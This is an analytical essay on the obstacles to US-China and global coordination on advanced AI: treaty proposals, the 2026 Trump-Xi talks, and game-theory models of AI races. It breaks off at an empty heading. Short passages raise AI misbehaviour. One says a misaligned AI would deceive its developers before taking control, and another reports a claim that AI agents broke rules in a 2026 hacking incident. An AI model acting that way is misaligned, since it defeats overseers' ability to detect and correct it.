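# Why global coordination on advanced AI has been hard to achieve: the fears, mistaken beliefs and inequalities of power that stand in its way

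## What global coordination on AI would involve, and how far it has come

Global coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) means that states, including the United States and China, accept common limits or rules on how they develop AI, by treaty or informal agreement. It mainly concerns advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the systems that developers expect to build next. Many scientists, campaigners and heads of AI companies want common limits of some kind. By early December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to limit what anyone may build, but they had agreed to talk, to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in major military decisions.

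Advocates of common limits give two reasons why national law is not enough. Some of the harms they fear, such as an engineered pandemic or AI systems that escape human control, would not stop at national borders. And a country that restrains only its own laboratories gives up an advantage without removing the danger, because laboratories elsewhere carry on. Company leaders describe the same problem. When Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown in September 2026, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk", as ABC News reported in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). A government that sees its position this way may decide to try to win the race rather than agree to a treaty.

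### The range of possible agreements

Proposals differ widely in what states would have to do. The least demanding are regular talks and an incident hotline, which one government could use to warn another that an AI system has done something dangerous. The hotline is meant to keep an accident from looking like an attack, and a government that uses it gives up only a little secrecy. The precedent is the line that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

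Governments that adopt shared principles agree on how developers should behave. The G7 group of rich democracies, for example, backs a set of principles from 2023 and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build AI models. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the framework through which companies report what they do to follow the code. A company that ignores the code may damage its reputation but faces no penalty.

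Red lines are agreed prohibitions on particular uses or behaviors of AI. Some would apply to people, such as a ban on governments using AI for mass surveillance or to design biological weapons. Others would apply to the AI systems, which developers would have to build so that they never copy themselves without permission, even when a user asks. A legally binding prohibition can still depend entirely on trust. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance.

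Verified limits on compute would restrict the development of AI itself. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI, supplied by specialised chips. Advocates focus on it because it is physical, which makes it easier to monitor than a rival's ideas. Advanced chips come from a handful of manufacturers, fill large buildings and use a great deal of electricity. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that capacity in use, times the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 30 days, perform about 10²⁵ operations. Under European Union law, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is already presumed to pose a systemic risk. An inspector who knows how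 many chips a site holds can therefore estimate the largest model that anyone could have trained there in a given time.

A treaty would turn a figure of this kind into an upper limit and add verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others comply. The parties would have to declare their chips and let outsiders examine how they use them. They would also have to lower the limit from time to time, because better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

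A permanent international agency would do the checking. Most proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. That agency cannot punish a violator, only report it to the United Nations Security Council. An AI agency could have equally narrow powers, or it could set safety standards, license large training runs and order a halt. With each added power, member states would give up another decision they now make themselves.

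A joint monopoly on development is the most demanding form of coordination. States would build the most advanced AI only in one shared project and forbid it everywhere else, including in their own companies and armed forces. The Baruch Plan, the United States' 1946 proposal to put atomic energy under international control, was roughly similar.

### What the main advocates ask for

Five proposals come up often in the debate, and they sit at different points on this range.

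The Global Call for AI Red Lines is an open letter that three nonprofit organisations launched in September 2025. It asks governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, and lets governments decide what the red lines should be. The Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 politicians and scientists signed it, including ten Nobel laureates and two of the founders of modern AI research, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Governments have not reached such an agreement, with weeks left before the deadline.

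In March 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers whose training runs exceed a set amount of compute would have to submit to audits of their models, security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if it found the risk unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap training runs, track chips and prohibit some kinds of research to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

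Plan A proposes a verified agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development, published it in July 2026.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI takes its name and its ambition from the 1946 proposal. It campaigns for a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would put the most dangerous AI under international control.

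These proposals differ on what should trigger a halt. Under the conditional treaty, development continues until an audit finds an unacceptable risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt development first and let it resume only once it could proceed safely, which places a much heavier burden on developers. AI companies have tended to ask for less than either. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing security concerns and threats, a measure at the hotline end of the range.

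### Treaties, declarations and UN bodies

One international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members across the continent, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the European Union, but not China. The treaty binds only states that ratify it, and it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to take effect. States that ratify must assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must give people remedies, such as a way to challenge decisions made with AI. These duties cover public authorities and private bodies acting for them. The treaty excludes national security and defence and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become, so a government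 could comply fully and still race its rivals to superintelligence.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts, who assess the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks to inform policy without prescribing it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and other groups compare their approaches. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, and its first session was set for July 2026. Neither body can oblige a state to do anything. Supporters hope the panel will give governments a common account of the facts before they bargain, much as the UN's climate panel did for global warming.

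A separate series of summits has moved away from the question of limits. The British government held the first in 2023 to discuss the risks of advanced AI, and South Korea kept safety as the theme in 2024. In Paris in 2025 the theme became "action", and the United States declined to join the closing statement. India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 with the theme of "impact", opened it to 300,000 people and focused on spreading AI to poorer countries. Switzerland will host the next in 2027.

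The New Delhi summit produced the Delhi Declaration. According to Brookings, the United States signed it alongside 91 other countries and international organisations, including the other G7 countries and China. No other recent text on AI has the support of both Washington and Beijing and so much of the rest of the world. Wide agreement was easier because the declaration is mostly about sharing the economic benefits of AI, and the frameworks it refers to are voluntary and non-binding. A signatory that did nothing afterwards would break no obligation. That explains how the United States could sign even though its representative at the summit, Michael Kratsios, repeated there that it would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings took the signature as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while refusing binding rules and new international bodies. But signing a text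 without obligations may reveal little about what a government would accept if there were obligations.

### The Trump-Xi meetings of 2026

The most important talks have been between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Their officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's successor, Donald Trump, met Xi three times between May and November 2026.

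Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that the two countries agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai judged that the visit had helped to bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue. Former American officials told Chow that the talks were welcome partly because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Two rivals can therefore both want a dialogue partly because it helps them compete.

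In September, China and the United States discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as calling this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Days later, Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists as its seventh item a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel of communication for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

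The White House announced the same two things under another name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, explained that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, so the name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating about superintelligence in the researchers' sense. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to adopt the term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The two texts, which ChinaTechNews.com Staff (2026) set side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, also differ slightly on the date of the next exchange. The American text has "by November 2026" and the Chinese text has "in November 2026".

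These commitments oblige the two governments to meet, exchange views and open a hotline, but not to report any particular event. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert. A hotline can work without a precise threshold, since an official who sees something alarming can call anyway, but then a government can also stay silent after an accident without breaking its commitments.

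Assessments of the Washington summit were modest. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described no major breakthroughs, though analysts in the article valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". The two leaders' statements fit her account. Xi spoke at the summit of keeping AI "always under human control", while Trump had told reporters earlier that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins". At the summit, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve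 American leadership.

In a speech on 10 November, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary and the American official most closely involved in the dialogue, said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. This would be useful to both and leave each government free to decide what to do with the results.

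The leaders met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in two versions. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, the rule applies to "major" military actions and operations, which would leave out most military uses of AI, from sorting intelligence to guiding a single drone. The word "involved" is also loose, since it could describe a commander who takes a few seconds to approve a list of targets that software drew up. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. As Bessent described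 it, it is a political commitment between two leaders, which extends the idea of the 2024 nuclear understanding to a much wider field in vaguer terms. In the same week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September. On 17 November, the day before the Shenzhen summit opened, EconoTimes described the November round as upcoming. In AsiaOne's version of his interview after the summit, Bessent listed the military understanding among the trip's main achievements but did not mention a session of the dialogue. Officials may have held one without announcing it.

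Trump and Xi have one more chance to meet this year, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami in mid-December. RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported Trump's statement that Xi would attend. The meeting will probably be about trade, because the two sides still have to settle a round of tariff cuts and the future of their tariff truce, and AsiaOne expected them to take up both in Miami. The wider G20 offers little room for an AI agreement either. According to Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, the United States had already hollowed out the group's agenda by July.

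### Four kinds of obstacle

The United States and China have a dialogue, a hotline in preparation, some shared principles and two informal understandings about weapons, but no verified limits of any kind. Advocates of coordination give four kinds of explanation for why it has not gone further.

Some obstacles to coordination are fears that the other side will cheat, that inspectors will steal secrets, that a treaty will take away a nation's right to govern itself, or that a world authority strong enough to enforce limits will become a dictatorship. Others are mistaken beliefs, for instance about what a rival government wants or what inspectors could detect. There are also conflicts of interest, in which each side understands the other and still prefers to compete. The last obstacle is unequal power between the state that leads in AI and the one that trails it, between both of them and the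 countries with no advanced AI industry, and between elected governments and the companies that build the technology.

Each group calls for a different remedy. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief, but it won't sway a government that has its facts right and expects to gain from the race. In practice the groups are hard to tell apart. Trump is reluctant to accept guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. His reluctance reflects a conflict of interest if leadership would protect the United States, but a mistaken belief if the advocates are right that uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger whichever country built it first.

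## Whether rival states face a dilemma, a problem of trust or a real conflict of interest

Advocates often describe the lack of common limits on AI as a coordination problem. That phrase covers three situations with different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, both states would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In a stag hunt, each state does better by holding back if it can trust its rival to do the same. In a conflict of interest, at least one state prefers the race to any agreement its rival would accept.

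The names come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept silent. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together. Either can leave to catch a hare alone, but has reason to do so only if he expects his partner to leave.

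### The three games in numbers

Suppose two states must each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 4. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Which game they are playing then depends on how much a state gets if it races while its rival holds back.

If racing alone is worth 12, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a state gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and each gets 4 when each could have had 10. Trust does not help, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still gains 2 by racing. A treaty would have to remove that gain, for instance with sanctions that lower a violator's payoff by more than 2.

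If racing alone is worth only 8, the game is a stag hunt. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 8p + 4(1 − p) from racing. These are equal when p is 2/3, so the state should hold back if p is higher and race if p is lower. Two governments that want restraint can end up racing because each is only 60% sure that the other will hold back. Inspections that raised their confidence above 2/3 would be enough to stop them, even without sanctions.

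Now suppose both governments believe that a race could produce AI that nobody controls, and that this cuts the value of racing alone to 2 and of racing together to 1. Holding back is still worth 10p, but racing is now worth 2p + (1 − p), so the threshold falls to 1/9 and even a deeply suspicious government would hold back. This threshold is a little too low, because uncontrolled AI would also harm a state that had held back. If that state gets −1 instead of 0, the threshold is 1/5, still far below 2/3.

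A conflict of interest arises if a state expects to win so easily that it values an open race at 11, more than it values mutual restraint. No amount of trust or inspection would then persuade it to sign an agreement, and its rival would have to offer it something else of value.

| Value to one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt, with fear of uncontrolled AI | Conflict of interest |
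|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 12 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 4 | 4 | 1 | 11 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | none is enough | above 2/3 | above 1/9 | none is enough |

The value of racing alone can fall from 12 to 2 just because a government changes its mind about the danger, even if the technology and the rival's behaviour stay the same.

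### How much danger it takes

Real governments do not have such numbers, but several researchers have worked out what the numbers depend on. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that wins the race receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, they are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates wins with a lower probability x. If either accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for the expected harm from less safe AI.

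A country whose rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating, but also takes on an expected harm of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the harm, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 80 = 20, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too if the expected harm is above 20.

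The fear of harm has no such effect on a country whose rival is already accelerating. Both countries will suffer the expected harm, c, in any case, and holding back only lowers the country's own chance of the prize. In the model, restraint is the better choice only if the probability that the rival holds back is greater than the gain divided by c. A country must therefore be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back if the expected harm is 40, but only more than 10% confident if it is 200.

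*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result for superintelligence. A side that builds it alone either wins or loses control, and losing control is a disaster for everyone. If a disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, building alone is worse than mutual restraint once the probability of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 10% for k = 9 and 1% for k = 99. The post notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement is possible in principle by the company leaders' own estimates.

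This is true but less encouraging than it sounds, because a state at exactly the 10% threshold would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. With the post's payoffs and k = 9, a state facing a 20% chance of disaster still needs to be 44% confident that its rival will hold back, and one facing a 50% chance needs to be 11% confident. The post also discusses the commentator Hunter Ash's objection that nuclear deterrence is no guide to AI because a state that loses this race could not retaliate. It replies that how bad losing would be does not affect whether the game is a stag hunt. But it does affect how much trust a state needs. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence needed at a 20% chance of disaster rises from 44% to 62%.

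Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach the same conclusion from the assumptions of people who favour racing, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. They argue that a race would risk war between great powers and loss of control over the AI, so rational states face a "trust dilemma" and should cooperate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that cooperation could become possible once a model of the race includes risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

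These results all depend on governments fearing disaster much more than defeat, and some may not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, in the spirit of the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". In the LessWrong model, a government that considers defeat as bad as disaster has a threshold of 50%. The model also allows for a plain conflict of interest, because a side that expects to win can prefer racing even to mutual restraint when the danger is low.

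A model in which states choose only once also poorly represents a race that lasts years, because states can punish each other for cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore added a version with many rounds, any of which may bring the decisive AI and end the game. When decisive AI is probably still far off, a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of cooperation for many rounds, so restraint can last if steady development benefits states more than racing in the meantime. As decisive AI gets closer, less time remains to punish cheating. An agreement is therefore easiest to keep when the technology still seems distant, which is also when politicians have the least reason to think about it.

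### Teams that trade safety for speed

The models discussed so far treat safety as a choice between two settings. The best-known model of an AI race instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents this model, and one of its results weakens the case for openness between rivals.

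In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

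When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, and cutting safety helps a team little because the gaps in capability between teams are usually too large for it to close. When µ is low, a small cut could decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its safety level alone. If no team knows its own or any rival's capability, a team that cuts its safety s by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds risk in the cases the team would have won anyway, which are one in n for n equal teams. The gain and the loss balance when s = µ/(e × n). Safety therefore falls as enmity rises and as more teams join, and if µ is at least e × n, the teams take no risks.

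They repeated the calculation for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. At µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

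Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing about any team's capability, including its own, can't tell when taking a risk would help it win. If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team has little to lose by taking risks. If every team's capability is known to all, the leader in a close race gives up as much safety as it needs to stay in front. Full openness can still be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% under full openness and 56% under private knowledge.

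A behavioural experiment supports part of this picture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns come from exploratory analysis of a laboratory game, and governments have advisers, budgets and voters that participants lack. Still, the results suggest that news of a rival's lead could make a state more reckless.

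Several of the model's assumptions fit today's race badly. In its safest case, teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defended this assumption in 2013 because nobody knew how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Developers now test their models constantly and publish many of the results, so in practice the choice is between partial and full knowledge of rivals. Secrecy has no general advantage in the model when those are the options. The model also assumes that safety always slows developers down, but Abraham and colleagues mention that accidents caused by haste might provoke a public backlash that stalls the developer.

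The model's most important omission is that its teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. In a stag hunt, a state needs to know whether its rival is holding back, and that knowledge makes the world safer. But the same inspection may also reveal how close the rival is in the race, as when an inspector counts its chips to check a limit.

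More recent economic models give more support to openness. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. Gan's own model follows three companies from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe, while a common rule lengthens the time to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the gap between racing and following the rule matters less than its cause. Under those assumptions, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than nine tenths of the gap.

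In Gan's model, companies would slow to the coordinated pace on their own if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams learn how much progress their rivals have made without learning their methods, so the leader still has a lead to defend. Gan's remedy would be hard to apply between states because the United States would have to share its methods with China as it discovered them. Gan lists foreign rivals' access to discoveries as one of the ways real publication falls short of the ideal.

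### Leicht's case against the coordination view

In both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, each state prefers mutual restraint to a race. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubts that this is true of AI. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance* (2025), Leicht argues that safety advocates wrongly assume that some set of rules would suit all the major powers and only needs to be designed. On this view, coordination is hard because the powers' interests conflict.

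The United States can regulate its own companies by domestic law whenever it wants, so it needs little from other countries on AI. It mostly wants unrelated things from them, such as military bases or help with export controls. A Chinese proposal would fail without American support. Verifying an agreement would require both powers to reveal secrets about systems they increasingly treat as strategic assets. Smaller powers lack the leverage and expertise to push the two into an agreement, and if they try, they appear to want to slow the leaders down so they can catch up.

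Leicht adds that timing is a problem, because governments disagree about how important AI is and will change their minds while they negotiate. The European Union's AI Act began as technical market regulation. Once AI became politically prominent, heads of government took over the negotiations, reopened the early compromises that officials had worked out and nearly let the law fail. A global treaty would take longer and meet more such changes of mind. Leicht therefore expects only narrow, reactive agreements, modelled on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Good arguments for ending the naval race had been available for years, but the powers signed when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships.

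One reply is that the American part of the argument covers only harms that American law can prevent. If the danger is that a laboratory in China loses control of its AI, the United States needs Chinese restraint, which it cannot get by regulating its own laboratories. Rendall and colleagues argue on these grounds that both powers have a vital interest in averting a race. Leicht describes incentives as governments currently see them, and these may differ from their real interests. If governments' interests conflict only because they underestimate the danger, the conflict would become a stag hunt once they changed their estimate.

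That reply does not defeat the argument about timing. If states' beliefs determine which game they are playing, and those beliefs will change repeatedly in the next few years, then an agreement that suits both sides this year may not suit them next year. A treaty could allow for this with regular reviews or limits that tighten only when agreed warning signs appear, but governments would have to negotiate those provisions under the same conditions.

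The events of 2026 partly support Leicht. The United States and China did begin to talk, which is more than the essay's title suggests, and they began before any AI catastrophe. But their agreement was narrow, came from bargaining between their two leaders and did not restrict AI development. This fits a prediction of "tough-love bilateral horse-trading" better than the hopes of treaty advocates. It does not show that a broader agreement is against either state's interest, since two governments in a stag hunt would also start with something small if they had little trust in each other.

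### Whether only a crisis would change the calculation

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper published in March by the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that a disaster might persuade governments to act if arguments do not. It shares much of Leicht's diagnosis and concludes that rapid progress may become possible only when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. The trigger could be a financial collapse, the misuse of autonomous weapons or a loss of control over an AI system. Wilkinson and colleagues do not wish for a crisis, and they call preparing for one "explicitly second-best".

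In these games, a crisis could help in two ways. It could lower the value that governments place on racing, as in the example where racing alone falls from 12 to 2. Because the crisis would be public, each government would also know that its rival had seen it, which gives each a reason to expect restraint from the other. An intelligence report that persuaded only one government would not give them that reason.

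Wilkinson and colleagues draw their evidence from earlier crises. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that the Cold War had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new international rules on bank capital and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world financial system. They attribute the financial reforms to harm that struck all major economies at once, causes that experts understood, and existing institutions that could act quickly.

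Other crises led to much less change. In 2017 the WannaCry malware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by official counts, but governments did not build a strong system for the next pandemic. They disputed where the virus came from, blamed each other and competed for vaccines. An AI disaster could easily lead to just as little change, since investigators might struggle to tell whether an attack came from a rival government, a criminal or a malfunctioning system.

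These precedents also differ from AI in that no government thought a banking collapse or a reactor fire had revealed a route to world leadership. The nuclear conventions after Chernobyl dealt with the safety of civilian reactors and left both superpowers' weapons alone. An AI crisis might demonstrate the technology's power as well as its danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argued in 2024 that governments alarmed enough to take the safety risk seriously would also see that military and economic predominance was at stake. In the RAND model, if a crisis doubles both the expected harm and the advantage of coming first, the ratio of gain to cost from accelerating stays the same, and so does the game.

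The effect of a crisis on the race therefore depends largely on whom it harms and whom it benefits. A failure that damaged both powers and benefited neither would make racing less attractive. A devastating cyberattack that one state carried out with superior AI would frighten its rival into trying to catch up, and the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han suggests that the rival would cut corners to do it. Wilkinson and colleagues partly agree, since they expect lasting rules mainly after crises that harm all major powers equally and leave none of them able to claim a strategic advantage.

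A crisis may also come too late. Rendall and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether anyone would detect an AI with the wrong goals before it took control, since such a system would have reason to deceive its developers. If the first unmistakable sign is a superintelligence that nobody can shut down, states will have no chance to negotiate. Even without deception, the time could be short. In Gan's model of an 18-month race, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. That proportion is an assumption, but any model in which progress speeds up and stronger systems are more dangerous will put much of the risk near the end.

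Smaller incidents could give earlier warning, but those in 2026 have not led to limits on AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems already knowingly break rules to pursue their goals, citing a hacking incident that summer involving OpenAI's agents and the software platform Hugging Face. Calls for a slowdown followed in September, but critics, including the Trump administration, warned of losing ground to competitors. The incident may have been too small. But it may be hard to tell in advance whether an incident large enough to change a government's mind would also be too large to recover from.

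To deal with the shortage of time, Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House recommend preparing draft treaties that governments could adopt in parts, emergency powers with triggers defined beforehand, and private channels between officials. They point to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which restricts a group of powerful greenhouse gases. American negotiators had a full draft years before other governments were willing to sign. Leicht also wants proposals ready "in the drawer", and warns that agreements made during a crisis can be bad ones, as the Treaty of Versailles was. A draft would save weeks of negotiation, but inspectors would still have to find and count the chips before either government could rely on the other's word.

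## Mistaken beliefs about rivals and about what is possible

A government that misjudges its rival may race even though both would have preferred to hold back. Many advocates of coordination think this is happening with AI and that better information would help, but it would help only where governments are mistaken. A misperception here means a belief that evidence available at the time would correct. Distrust which that evidence supports is justified, even if later evidence proves it wrong.

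The American and Chinese governments each have some reason to distrust the other. In April 2026 the White House accused China of stealing American AI companies' intellectual property on an industrial scale. According to Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026), the accusation appeared to rest on the companies' suspicion that Chinese developers had used thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from their models. Chinese officials can point to Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026, which called for cooperation with China on safety but also called for the United States to slow China's progress. There is evidence for both the American fear of theft and the Chinese fear of containment, and reminding the two countries that they share a danger will not remove these fears.

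Three other beliefs are more doubtful: that China is racing to build superintelligence, that the other side would never agree to limits, and that nobody could say what a treaty should contain.

### How fear can confirm itself

The American political scientist Robert Jervis's spiral model, set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), describes how two frightened states can each come to see the other as an aggressor. A state that feels threatened builds up its forces. Its leaders know that they mean no harm and assume that their rival knows it too. The rival sees only the build-up, takes it for aggression and arms in response. The first state's leaders believe that they have threatened nobody, so they conclude that the rival was hostile all along. Each side's own actions have produced the evidence that seems to confirm its fear.

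A government that does not realise its rival may be afraid of it can read too much hostility into the rival's actions. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival wants dominance and a 70% chance that it only wants to be safe. The rival then builds a great many data centres. A rival that wanted dominance would do so 90% of the time, and one that only wanted to be safe would do so 80% of the time, because it too fears falling behind. The news should raise the government's estimate of hostile intent only from 30% to 33%. But a government that cannot imagine frightening anyone may assume that a peaceful rival would build so much only 20% of the time. The same news then raises its estimate to 66%, and a second expansion raises it to 90%. Long before its estimate reached 90%, the government would have lost the confidence in its rival that it needs to hold back in a stag hunt.

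Jervis thought the spiral model fit only some arms races. He set it against a deterrence model, in which the rival really is an aggressor and treats concessions as weakness, as Germany did in the 1930s. The two models call for opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, and firmness has the opposite effect on each. A government has to judge which kind of rival it faces, and it can learn little from a build-up because both kinds arm themselves.

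There are signs of a spiral in AI. Samm Sacks, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) reports that a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Before the Washington summit of September 2026, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country (Thorbecke, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, 2026). Other Chinese commentators took the American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared losing (Asia Times, 2026). So even an offer to talk can be seen as a competitive move.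 However, these are the reactions of commentators and one conference guest, and they do not show that Beijing changed its plans.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

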